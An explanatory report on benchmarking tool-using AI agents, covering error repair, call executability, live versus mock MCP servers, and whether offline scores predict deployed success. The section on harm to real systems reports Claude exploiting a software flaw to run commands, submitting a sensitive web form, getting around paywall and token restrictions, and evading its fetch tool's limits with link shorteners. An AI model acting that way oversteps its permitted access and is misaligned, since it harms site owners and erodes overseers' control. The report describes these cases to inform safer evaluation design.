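Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and desktop programs, mostly with mouse and keyboard. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. One agent booking a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed on the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

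Repair on this scale would considerably raise the predicted completion rate. If a model makes an error on 5% of calls and repairs half of those errors, its effective accuracy per call is 97.5%, and it completes 86% of six-call tasks instead of 74%.

When agents repaired all the errors in a run, they completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was no better than repairing none (18.0%), presumably because a single unrepaired error can make a task fail. Easier tasks may produce errors that are easier to fix, so these figures don't prove that repair caused the success. Some errors seem to have been harmless, since agents sometimes completed the task without repairing any.

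An agent is more likely to repair an error if it gets an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately made tools fail in 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The six models tested treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so they detected fewer than 58.8% of the wrong values. Kraishan tested faults in tools, but the same difficulty probably applies to models' own mistakes. For example, a model that enters a malformed date gets an error message, but if it searches for the wrong customer, it gets a normal-looking record.

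Models also differ in how well they recover from mistakes. *MENTOR* (2025) reports that an invalid tool call lowered a large model's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, but lowered a small model's from 73.2% to 43.4%. Two such models could score the same on a test that supplies the history, because the tester removes every mistake before either model has to deal with it.

Some agents never notice a mistake even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

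In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the first serious error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A language model made these judgments, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes in general. The results suggest that many agents fail even though they have the information they need to recover.

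### Completed tasks with calls that could not run

Repair also means that a successful run can contain bad calls. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks after each call whether every call so far could run. A call can run if the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, any values the call refers to exist, and the system is in a state that allows the action. The first-error depth is the position of the first call that could not run. In a six-call trajectory, it is a number from 1 to 6, or 7 if every call could run. The check needs no gold trajectory, so an agent gets full credit for an unusual route that works.

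In one example, an agent has to remove a contact. It first uses the contact's phone number instead of the stored identifier, and the system rejects the call. The agent then searches for the number, gets the identifier and removes the contact. It completes the task, but its first-error depth is 1.

The success rate combines runs with and without such errors:

P(success) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

Here q is the share of trajectories in which every call could run, s is the success rate among those trajectories, and r is the success rate among the rest. For example, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Every call could run in only ten trajectories, and all ten succeeded, so q is 0.05 and s is 1. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded, so r is 0.73. In total, 148 of the 200 trajectories succeeded, or 74%, and 93% of those successes included at least one call that couldn't run.

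That agent wrote a plan before its first call and then followed it. The table compares this design with three others, all using GPT-5.4 on the same tasks.

| Agent design | Tasks completed | Every call could run (q) | Completed after a call that couldn't run (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61% | 69% | 0% of 61 |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78% | 78% | 0% of 44 |
| Plan followed | 94% | 47% | 88% of 106 |
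| Plan checked, then followed | 94% | 94% | 0% of 12 |

The last two designs have the same success rate of 0.94, so task completion alone doesn't distinguish them, but with the unchecked plan, every call could run in only 0.47 of the trajectories. A team that judged agents only by whether their calls could run would choose the agent with no plan over the one with an unchecked plan, and would complete a third fewer tasks as a result.

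The last column is strange because the same model recovered in none of 117 runs under three designs but in 88% of 106 runs under the fourth. The unchecked plans probably led to less harmful bad calls, such as attempts with an identifier the agent hadn't looked up yet, since skill at repair can hardly explain so large a gap. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark, the gap was smaller but still large (73% against 15% to 27%).

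How much these bad calls matter to a company depends on what they can do. If a search is rejected and the agent repeats it with a corrected date, the company loses only a little time and money. For lookups like this, the success rate is the more useful figure, and a checker that prevents every rejected call may not be worth paying for.

Mistakes are riskier when a call makes a payment or deletes something. In the contact example, the system rejected the phone number only because no contact had that identifier. If one had, the call would have deleted the wrong contact. Frequent rejections can therefore suggest that an agent is guessing, even if every task in the test succeeds. Retrying is also risky, because the first attempt may have gone through. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that when current agent frameworks restore an agent to an earlier point, the agent can repeat actions that already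 took effect, including payments.

The most harmful calls may also pass the check. In one of the retail tasks that Kher and colleagues used, a customer asked only for a prepaid return label. With the full tool list, GPT-5.4 tried to start the return, an action it could not have undone.

On a third benchmark, τ³-bench, agents often passed the check but failed the task. Across its 164 airline and retail tasks, every call could run in 93% to 95% of GPT-5.4's trajectories, depending on the design, but the agents completed only 43% to 51% of the tasks. Checking the plan first brought no clear benefit. Even with the most successful design, nearly half of the trajectories with no rejected calls failed. Because agents can fail tasks despite a good tool-choice score and can also complete them despite bad calls, a team whose agents move money or delete records needs to check both the result and the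 calls that led to it.

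## Why live tool servers are often left out of benchmarks

A tester has to run the tools to check the result of a task. The most realistic way is to connect the agent to live servers, as MCP-Atlas does, but many benchmark builders avoid this for five main reasons: many servers don't start, many need credentials, data and tool lists change, heavy use is slow and expensive, and a test can do damage. A tester who avoids live servers for these reasons can still run tool calls on a mock server or on a private copy of real software.

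### Servers that don't start

Afsar measured how many published servers work at all. On 22 August 2026, the official MCP registry, a public directory, held 24,135 servers. Afsar drew 400 at random from the active ones that install through npm, a JavaScript package system, and run on the user's own machine. A program launched each server once, without credentials, and attempted the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on a protocol version.

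| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the exchange | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to complete it | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The sample puts the share of working servers between 44% and 54% with 95% confidence. Sampling error is a smaller problem than the program's trying each server only once. The program also cut off servers that took too long, so a slow installation or a brief network fault counted as a failure, and Afsar treats 48.8% as a lower bound. Some of the 150 failures may have been credential problems, because a server without its key can crash before reporting that the key is missing.

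The sample also covers only one type of installation, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August, down from 35.1% in July. About half of the registry's servers exist only as remotely hosted services, and the sample can't show how many of those work.

For hosted servers, Afsar cites a finding that 41.6% of internet-facing servers disappeared within three days. The figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security study that scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 no longer responded as MCP servers on 24 July.

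The 41.6% comes from one pair of scans, and results seem to have varied a lot between scans. Between 18 and 21 July the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of addresses to check grew by only 13%. On 24 July the number fell to 296, even though the list was slightly longer. The number of working servers probably didn't triple in three days, so the scanner may have reached more of them on some days than on others. Padilla also mentions developers' laptops going offline and hosting platforms restarting, and some of those servers may have come back the next day. Many servers in such a scan are short-lived experiments that no benchmark builder would pick. The 41.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often an established company's server disappears.

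Benchmark builders could choose servers that work. When Afsar ran the same program on 24 reference and popular servers, 16 (66.7%) started. With so few servers, the confidence interval runs from 47% to 82%, so the advantage over the random draw could be due to chance. Benchmark builders could also repair broken servers. Afsar describes MCPZoo, a research collection whose builders used a team of AI agents to fix servers and got 37,288 of 64,611 running.

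When benchmark builders choose popular servers or repair broken ones, their results don't show how many servers would have failed for an ordinary user. This matters little for comparing models, since a server that never starts fails for every model, but it matters more to a company whose customers choose and install their own servers.

Intermittent server failures do more harm to a comparison. If a task needs three servers and each is independently available 99% of the time, about 3% of attempts will hit an outage regardless of the model. Two models tested on different days may hit different outages, in which case a gap of two or three points between their scores means little. Mock servers remove nearly all of this noise. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared several ways of presenting tools to agents, using 12 mock servers with 42 tools in total. Only one of its 1,785 runs had an infrastructure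 fault, which came from the small model that picked tools for the agent.

### Credentials

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, wanted real servers that anyone could run without signing up. They collected 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace, dropped those that needed keys, and then removed poor implementations by hand. They kept 70 servers, or 1.3% of the original configurations, with 527 tools in total.

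Mo and colleagues write that most MCP servers need a key or an account with another service, while Afsar found that only 13.3% needed credentials. They drew on different directories, but their findings probably differ mainly because they define needing a key differently. Afsar checked whether a server would start and list its tools. A server can list an email tool without a key and then reject the first call, so the 13.3% leaves out servers that start without credentials but need them to do useful work.

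Anyone testing tool choice needs only a server's list of tools. The 195 servers that started in Afsar's sample listed 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal error in its declared input format. A tester can therefore collect good, real tool descriptions even from servers that would be useless for an end-to-end test.

Restricting a benchmark to servers that don't need keys also changes what it tests. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks on office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel and shopping, and much of this work needs only public information and local files. Servers that need keys often give access to private data, such as a person's mail or a company's customer records. An agent working with such data has to respect permissions and can do lasting damage, so a high score on LiveMCPBench is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with customer accounts.

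Testers can instead open dedicated accounts and fill them with invented records, but anyone who wants to repeat the test has to set up the same accounts.

Some of LiveMCPBench's findings also did not require live servers. Mo and colleagues attribute nearly half of the agents' failures to the search for suitable tools among the benchmark's 527. A tester could study much of that problem with a stored list of the tools, without running any servers.

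### Data and tool lists that change

One task in *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 101 tasks on 41 servers, asks for the five newest open issues in the code repository kubernetes/kubernetes. A stored answer would go out of date as soon as somebody opened another issue, so *LiveMCP-101* stores a plan for each task instead. At test time, a reference agent follows the plan step by step while the tested agent, running in parallel, gets only the request and 76 to 125 tools to choose from. A language model then scores the tested agent's result against the reference agent's, and only the top score counts as success.

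A model drafted the plans, and correcting them took about 120 hours of PhD-level labour, or roughly 1.2 hours per task. Yin and colleagues checked each task over several trials, but the judge may still mark a correct answer wrong if the reference agent makes a mistake or hits an outage, or if someone opens a new issue between the two agents' calls. If a server renames a tool, any plan that uses it stops working until somebody fixes it.

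The method also favours tasks that a fixed sequence of steps can solve. Troubleshooting is harder to write as a plan because each step depends on the result of the last. Running a plan live keeps the answer current, but the task's difficulty can still change. One of the harder tasks asks for every Airbnb within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena, for one night 59 days ahead, at $150 to $160. That search could return a long list on some days and nothing on others, so scores from different months aren't comparable unless the testers rerun all the models.

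LiveMCPBench relies on its language-model judge to handle answers that change over time. Mo and colleagues also package their servers in a container, a sealed environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container keeps the server software the same, but the news and weather data that the servers retrieve still change. These changes may have added to the spread of scores when auditors ran the benchmark 23 times.

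Testers can also pin versions by installing the same release of each server every time. For a server that runs locally, pinning usually keeps the tool list fixed, though the test gradually falls behind the version people use. Pinning doesn't work for a hosted server, because its operator decides when to update it. Servers available only as hosted services rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry in the 39 days before Afsar's draw. Two snapshots are too few to establish a trend, but if the share keeps growing, pinning will work for a shrinking share of the servers agents use.

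Stored tool lists go out of date faster for some servers than for others. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 registry entries for 89 days. Only 8.6% of the servers had their descriptions rewritten in that time, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all the changes. A server's tools can change without any change to its registry entry, so tool lists may change more often than the descriptions do. But fetching a list again takes little effort, so a tester can do it before each round of tests and review only the tools that changed.

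### Rate limits and cost

Services often limit how many calls one user can make in an hour, and measuring reliability takes many calls. The repeated runs in the ThinkingBox study came to 182,520 attempts. If each attempt took ten calls, a service that allowed 5,000 calls an hour would need about 15 days to handle all 1.8 million. ThinkingBox avoids such limits by running its own copies of the tools.

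A call that exceeds a server's usage limit returns an error unrelated to the model's ability, as happened with some of BFCL's executed calls. Testers can spread calls out or retry those that hit the limit. But a team without enough calls will probably cut repeated attempts at each task first, which removes the evidence on whether an agent succeeds every time.

Cost is a weaker argument than rate limits for leaving out live servers, because much of the expense of a test comes from the model. In *GATEWAYBENCH*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MCP gateways, programs that sit between an agent and many servers and decide how to present the tools. They ran their main experiments only once because of time and cost, even though the extra tools they added did nothing when called. Gateways that show the model every tool used an average of 8,300 tokens per turn with no extra tools and 233,300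 with 1,500 of them. Tokens are the pieces of text by which model providers usually charge. Replacing live tools with mocks would save none of those tokens, because the tool list would stay the same length.

### Harm to real systems

An agent with live tools can also do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case, in which its model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade its web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site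 Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a benchmark run would cause harm, because they come from everyday use inside the company as well as from evaluations, and they concern websites more than MCP servers. But in two of the four categories Claude worked around a restriction, so a tester can't assume that restricting a tool will contain an agent. A tool-choice test carries no such risk, but it would miss some of this behaviour. When Claude got around the limits of the fetch tool, the tool may well have been the right choice, with the problem in the address Claude gave it.

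A cautious tester might allow only tools that read data. MCP lets a server label each tool as read-only or potentially destructive, but the labels are optional. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had no safety labels. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and the other 122 labelled none. The labels that do exist are unverified claims by the server's author. For most tools, the tester has to read the description or the code to decide whether the tool only reads data.

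MCP-Atlas avoids most of the danger by using only tasks that read data. This excludes refunds, deletions and messages to customers, where mistakes do the most harm. Reading data can still cause problems, though. Claude, for example, reached data that it should have paid for.

Running real software on invented data, as Ivanov and colleagues did with Odoo, keeps the test more realistic. If their agent placed a wrong order, the software would process it as usual, but no supplier would receive it. Such tests can include costly mistakes, but only with software that the tester can host and reset.

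### What mock servers hide

The table compares four kinds of stand-in by what happens after a call and which failures a test can miss as a result.

| Stand-in | What a call does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real descriptions with nothing behind them, as Zheng and colleagues used | Returns an error | A wrong tool that returns believable data or changes a record |
| Simulated services, as in StableToolBench | Returns an imitation of the service's reply | Mistakes that the real service would reject but the imitation accepts |
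| Fixed test data, as in MCP-GRANITE | Returns a prepared response | Slow replies, outages and unexpected formats |
| Invented records that reset, as Rai used | Reads or changes the records | Expired credentials, and changes made by other people |

Listing real tools without running them is the easiest way to build a long, realistic tool list. Zheng and colleagues collected 11,118 tool descriptions from 251 real servers and added up to 1,500 of them to an agent's tools. The tools needed for the tasks still ran, but every call to an added tool returned the same standard error. The test therefore needed no credentials for the added tools, and calls to them couldn't cause side effects.

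An added tool that suited the task would have failed only because no live server was behind it, so a language model removed every server whose tools overlapped with the subject of the task. This was fair to the agents, but it left out the tools most likely to confuse them. For example, an agent booking a trip had to ignore hundreds of irrelevant tools but never had to choose between five tools described as booking hotels.

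The results are consistent with the added tools being easy to rule out. With GPT-5.4 and gateways that show every tool, the average success rate on 150 tasks fell from 87.2% with no added tools to 83.3% with 1,500. With gateways that let the agent search for tools, it was 85.1% with no added tools and 85.6% with 1,500. These are single runs, and one gateway's success rate went from 89.3% to 84.0%, back to 89.3% and then down to 78.0% as the list grew, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Tools that more closely resembled the correct ones might well have caused a larger drop.

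A standard error message also makes a wrong choice easy to notice. In Kraishan's experiment, models reacted to an explicit error far more often than to a wrong value that looked plausible. An agent that picks the wrong tool from a live list may get someone else's booking instead of an error.

Zheng and colleagues also tested three gateways on tasks with real servers. As the number of added tools grew from 158 to 358, success stayed roughly level for two gateways and fell for the third only at 358. The clearest losses in the main experiment came with 1,000 tools or more, so this trial used too few tools to confirm them.

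Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of the services in ToolBench, a large benchmark from 2023, were no longer available. StableToolBench (2024) simulates services so that tasks remain usable after the real services have gone. However, the simulator's mistakes can become part of the test. If an agent enters an impossible date for a flight and the simulator returns a believable timetable, the agent might pass a task that it would have failed on the real service unless it corrected the date. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing simulated replies with real ones while the service is still running.

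Fixed test data lets testers change one thing at a time. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) studied how many tools a server should split its functions into. They built mock servers for nine subjects, such as farming and smart homes, and offered the same functions as eight to ten narrow tools, four broader ones, two, or one. Each test condition started from the same data in a fresh container. They ran nine small models, for a total of 8,748 runs. A live server would not have suited this study well, because testers usually can't redesign its tools.

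| Tools offered | Tool-choice F1 | Expected arguments matched | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.59 | 20% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 40% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 26% | 36% |

Tool choice was best with two tools, but the models completed the most tasks with four. With a single tool, F1 was only 0.63 because this version of the measure also counts missing and surplus calls, and the models made no call in 28.2% of those runs. Across the nine subjects, F1 stayed between 0.61 and 0.67, while task completion ranged from 20% in healthcare to 61% in industrial settings. A tester who looked only at tool names would have picked the two-tool design, which completed fewer tasks, and missed nearly all of the difference in task completion between subjects. Measuring task completion required executing the tool calls, but it did not require live servers.

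The prepared responses don't show how real devices behave. A real door lock might take ten seconds to respond or drop its connection halfway through a task. Paschalides and colleagues note that their time and energy figures cover only the agent's side, and they leave live servers to future work.

Rai's mock servers are closer to a working product, because calls change records and the checker inspects those records afterwards. Rai kept only tasks that a reference program could solve and that gave the same result every time. This makes failures easier to interpret but leaves out the ambiguous requests that real users make. The 119 tasks in the main test come from just 21 templates, so they are less varied than 119 separately written tasks would be.

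Even on a mock, small design decisions can change scores a lot. In one of Rai's set-ups, the agent writes a short program that calls the tools, and each tool comes with a handwritten note on the form of its reply. Without the notes, success fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma 4 and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron 3 Nano, but only from 99.2% to 97.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. This effect couldn't have appeared on a mock that returned only errors. A tester who documents replies carefully may overestimate how well a weaker model will do on real servers with less careful documentation.

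### How realistic the tool lists are

A benchmark without live servers can still use their tool descriptions, or its builders can write or generate their own. Afsar checked whether artificial tool lists resemble real ones by looking for near-duplicates, meaning tools with almost the same name and description. After removing exact repeats, Afsar represented each tool by its words and word pairs, weighting rarer ones more heavily, and compared every pair of tools within a list. Two tools counted as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.70, where 0 means no shared words and 1 means the same weighted mix of words and word pairs.

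| Source of the tools | Distinct tools | Tools with a near-duplicate | Tools with one in another task or server |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 2,724 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| Real MCP servers | 2,756 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

BFCL contains much more repetition than real servers do, while UltraTool, another tool-use benchmark, contains less, so no single correction works for all artificial lists. UltraTool looks so varied only because Afsar first removed exact repeats, which were 85.6% of its raw records.

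Whether a model sees near-duplicates together matters as much as how many there are. In BFCL, nearly all of them belong to different tasks, so a model rarely has to choose between them. They become a problem when a tester pools the functions into one long list, as Repantis and colleagues did. With real tools, near-duplicates come from the same server, typically in families such as one tool to list records and another to fetch a single record. A model connected to that server sees them together and is likely to confuse them.

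Different servers may often offer similar tools, despite the 0.0% for real servers. Afsar drew 400 of 7,258 eligible servers, and about half of those started. If a tool had exactly one near-duplicate on another eligible server, the chance that the sample also contained it would be 5.5% times about one half, or less than 3%. The comparison also looks only at wording, so two email tools with differently worded descriptions count as unrelated. Li and colleagues found many tools named `send_email` in their much larger collection. The sampling problem doesn't affect the 2.8%, because Afsar included every tool from each server that started. To get a realistic mix of similar tools, a tester can store the complete tool lists of all the servers that a product connects to and show them to the model together.

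## Checking an offline score against deployment

Even with a realistic tool list and a careful grader, an offline test runs on requests that somebody wrote or stored. To find out whether a better score means more successful users, a team has to compare its offline results with those from the deployed product. That comparison can test whether the offline score equals the deployed one, whether it ranks systems correctly, and whether a change in it predicts a change in deployed success.

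### Level, order and change

An offline score matches the deployed score if a model that picks the right tool on, say, 85% of a team's stored requests also does so on 85% of real requests. This is hard to achieve because the score depends on the mix of requests and the tools listed, and both usually differ in deployment. A team needs the two scores to match if it wants to promise a certain standard of service. It doesn't need them to match to choose between systems, since a test that overstates every system's accuracy by 15 points still ranks them correctly.

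When a team picks a model, how the models rank matters most, and the ranking can be wrong even on respected tests. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Cursor built its own test from its engineers' real sessions and reports that this test agrees better with developers' results. However, Cursor's engineers may ask for different things than its customers do.

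A team that edits tool descriptions every week needs the score to predict the effect of each edit. A score can rank models correctly without doing this. Strong models tend to be good at both choosing tools and the steps that follow, so tool-choice accuracy and end-to-end accuracy rise together across models, but an edit may affect only one of them. In TRAJECT-Bench, exact tool matches correlated closely with correct answers across ten models, yet adding ReAct to Claude 4 increased its exact matches and reduced its correct answers.

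### Predicting the effect of a change

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a surrogate outcome, such as a blood marker, in place of one that takes longer to measure, such as survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a good surrogate: once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help you predict the real outcome.

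For an agent, this would mean that the old and new versions succeed equally often in sessions where they choose the right tool, and also equally often in sessions where they choose the wrong one. The hypothetical systems A and B would fail this condition because they completed 70% and 85% of tasks after choosing the right tool.

Prentice's condition concerns individual patients within one trial. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a release decision depends instead on whether past product changes with larger offline gains also had larger gains in deployment. Medical statisticians call this kind of relationship trial-level surrogacy, and here each product change counts as one trial.

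Schultzberg proves that either condition can hold without the other. Tool choice might account for the whole effect of every change, for example, but if a point of accuracy were worth three points of success in one change and nothing in the next, the offline gain would be a poor guide. The trial-level relationship is also easier to check, because it doesn't require both measurements on the same session. A team only needs a record of past changes with both differences, such as this invented one, in percentage points:

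| Change (invented data) | Tool-choice accuracy, offline | Task success, deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded two descriptions that the model confused | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Stated when not to use each tool | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| Renamed three tools | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Shortened every description | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Added a sample request to each description | +8.0 | +3.0 |
| Required a tool call on every request | +5.0 | −2.0 |
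| Made the tools return clearer error messages | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Switched to a cheaper model | −1.0 | −4.0 |

Across the five edits to names and descriptions, the correlation is 0.99, and each one-point gain in the offline score corresponds to a gain of about 0.4 points in deployed success. If the next description edit raises the offline score by five points, the team can expect deployed success to rise by about two points. Real data would be much noisier, and five changes would be too few to rely on.

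Across all eight changes, the correlation is only 0.53. Requiring a tool call raises the score on a test in which every request needs one, but it hurts users who only want an explanation. Clearer error messages can't affect the score on a test that runs no tools. The team could therefore use its score for description edits, but not for a new model or a change to the tools.

Grouping the changes after seeing the results would be misleading, because almost any set of results contains a subset in which offline and deployed effects appear related. Schultzberg recommends defining the groups in advance, and also shows that combining groups can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within them. In one constructed example, offline and deployed effects were unrelated within each of two groups but had a squared correlation of 0.81 when the groups were combined.

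### Noise in the record

Both columns of such a table contain sampling error, which weakens the visible relationship much as wrong verdicts do. Schultzberg gives the size of the effect as

observed R² = (reliability of offline differences) × (reliability of deployed differences) × true R²,

where R² is the squared correlation and reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measured differences that comes from real differences. In his example of a customer-support agent, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. A team could easily dismiss a useful offline test on that evidence. If the team knows the sampling error of each measurement, it can subtract that error's contribution and recover an estimate of the true relationship.

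Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule for releasing changes. With his example's numbers and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the team releases a change if the offline score rises by at least 2.94 points, drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02, and runs a randomised comparison on users for anything in between, which is about 80% of changes. The rule assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the team knows the relationship exactly. In simulations where the team estimated the relationship from 200 past changes of one kind, which is more than most teams have, the average risk stayed within the limit, but some sets of past changes gave rules that exceeded it.

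On real data, the same method gave a much less useful rule. Schultzberg took 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy and had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in the rating explained about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks, even after the correction for noise. The resulting rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to a randomised test. The measurements were precise, but clarity was the wrong thing to measure for predicting clicks. A precise tool-choice score could fail in the same way if users' problems mostly arise after the agent has chosen a tool.

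### Four designs, from the safest to the riskiest

A team needs to observe a new version under real conditions to fill in the deployed column. The table lists four designs for doing this, in order of risk to users.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new version answers logged requests | Tool choice on the real mix of requests | How users would have responded |
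| Shadow run | The new version gets a copy of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers | Tool choice, delays and errors under live conditions | The result of any action the team has to block |
| Small release | A few percent of users get the new version | Real outcomes and frequent serious faults | Small differences in success |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which version each user gets | The average effect on any outcome the product records | Rare harms, and outcomes that nobody records |

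A replay is still an offline test, but it removes one source of error because the requests come from users instead of engineers. It works best on the first request of a conversation. Later messages respond to the old version's replies, so the new version continues a conversation it didn't produce, as in a test with supplied history. If the replay runs tools, their data may also have changed since the user made the request.

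A shadow run solves the problem of old data. The new version could answer the April question in full, because it would only need to read GitHub's records. It could not merge a pull request, because the old version is already doing so for the user. The team would have to block the second merge or send it to a mock. Running two versions also doubles the calls to live servers, which may exceed their rate limits.

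A small release exposes some users to the new version's mistakes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank launched each version of a customer-support agent to 1% of traffic before widening the release. A small release mainly guards against frequent serious faults. If 1,000 sessions pass without a serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as three in every thousand sessions, with 95% confidence.

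Users who choose to join an early release may differ from those who don't, so a difference in success may come from the users instead of the version. Random assignment removes this problem, whether the new version gets 1% of traffic or 50%. It also protects against outside events, such as a server outage, because both groups experience them at the same time.

### How many sessions a comparison takes

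Suppose the old version completes 70% of sessions and the team hopes the new one completes 72%. For two equal groups, the number of sessions each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With 0.70 and 0.72, n comes to about 8,100 sessions per group, or 16,200 in total. A rise to 75% would take only about 1,250 per group, while a rise to 71% would take about 32,600.

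In the invented record above, a five-point gain in tool-choice accuracy corresponded to a gain of about two points in success. A team could measure the five-point gain in an afternoon with a few hundred or a few thousand stored requests, but it would need 16,200 real sessions to confirm the two-point gain. This difference in effort is the main reason to use an offline score. It also explains why teams have precise deployed results for so few past changes.

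How long the comparison takes depends on how the team splits its traffic. With 10,000 sessions a day, the team could finish in under two days by splitting them evenly between the old and new versions. If only 1% of sessions got the new version, the comparison would take about 40 days, even with all other sessions as the control group.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. A frequent user tends to make similar requests, so ten sessions from one user provide less information than ten from different users. If each user contributes m sessions whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the required number of sessions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five sessions per user and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 14,500 sessions instead of 8,100.

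### Copilot's tool routing

One of the few published comparisons on tool selection comes from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. In the code editor VS Code, Copilot has about 40 built-in tools, and MCP servers can add hundreds more. *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes how GitHub's engineers sorted similar tools into groups that the model opens when needed. Opening the wrong group wastes time, so a routing step predicts which tools the model will need and shows them at the start. It compares the embedding of the request (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) with the embedding of each tool.

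In offline tests, GitHub measured how often the right tool was already visible when the model needed it. In deployment, it reported the share of tool calls for which routing had already made the called tool visible.

| | New routing | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 94.5% | 69.0% (static list) | 25.5 points |
| In use | 72% | 19% (old method) | 53 points |

The new routing did better than the comparison method both offline and in use. However, its share was 22.5 points lower in use than offline, and the comparison method's share was 50 points lower. The offline figures therefore overstated how often users would have the right tool ready and understated the gap between the methods.

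The evidence does not fully support GitHub's conclusion that real use confirms the offline gains. The 72% comes from VS Code's Insiders channel, an early version that people choose to install, and the 19% comes from the Stable channel that most people use. Insiders users may connect different MCP servers or give Copilot different work, and the two versions of the editor may differ in other ways. These differences probably don't explain the entire 53-point gap, but how much they do explain is unknown.

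The two measurements may also count different things. An offline test can use a gold label to identify the needed tool, but no such label exists in use, so the deployment figure covers the tools the model called, including any it called by mistake. GitHub doesn't say whether the "old method" in use was the static list from the offline comparison, or whether both figures treat always-visible tools the same way. It also reports a 27.5-point improvement in coverage, but 94.5 minus 69.0 is 25.5, and the gain over a third method, in which a language model selected the tools, is 7 points.

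Even a perfect comparison of tool visibility wouldn't show that users completed more tasks. GitHub reports that its changes raised success rates by two to five points, but those results come from two coding benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified. In the randomised comparison on users, which measured speed, responses finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average. GitHub attributes this to a separate change that cut the default list from 40 tools to 13. The case supports only the conclusion that, for one large change, an offline measure of tool visibility agreed in direction with a similar measure in use.

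### Copilot code review

A second GitHub case concerns the cost and quality of whole tasks, not only tool selection. Copilot code review reads a proposed change to a project and comments on likely problems. Its engineers replaced its own tools for exploring code with three that other Copilot products share: `grep` to search text, `glob` to find files and `view` to read them. They expected an easy improvement, but in offline benchmarks the reviews cost more and produced fewer useful comments, according to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*.

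The engineers found the cause in the records of the agent's calls. The instructions that came with the shared tools suited a general coding assistant, which often has to understand a whole project. Following them, the review agent searched widely, guessed at file paths and read large amounts of unrelated code. The engineers rewrote the instructions so that the agent would start from the proposed change, search for specific evidence and open a file only after identifying the lines it needed. In production, reviews then cost about 20% less than in the control group, and GitHub saw no drop in quality serious enough to stop the release.

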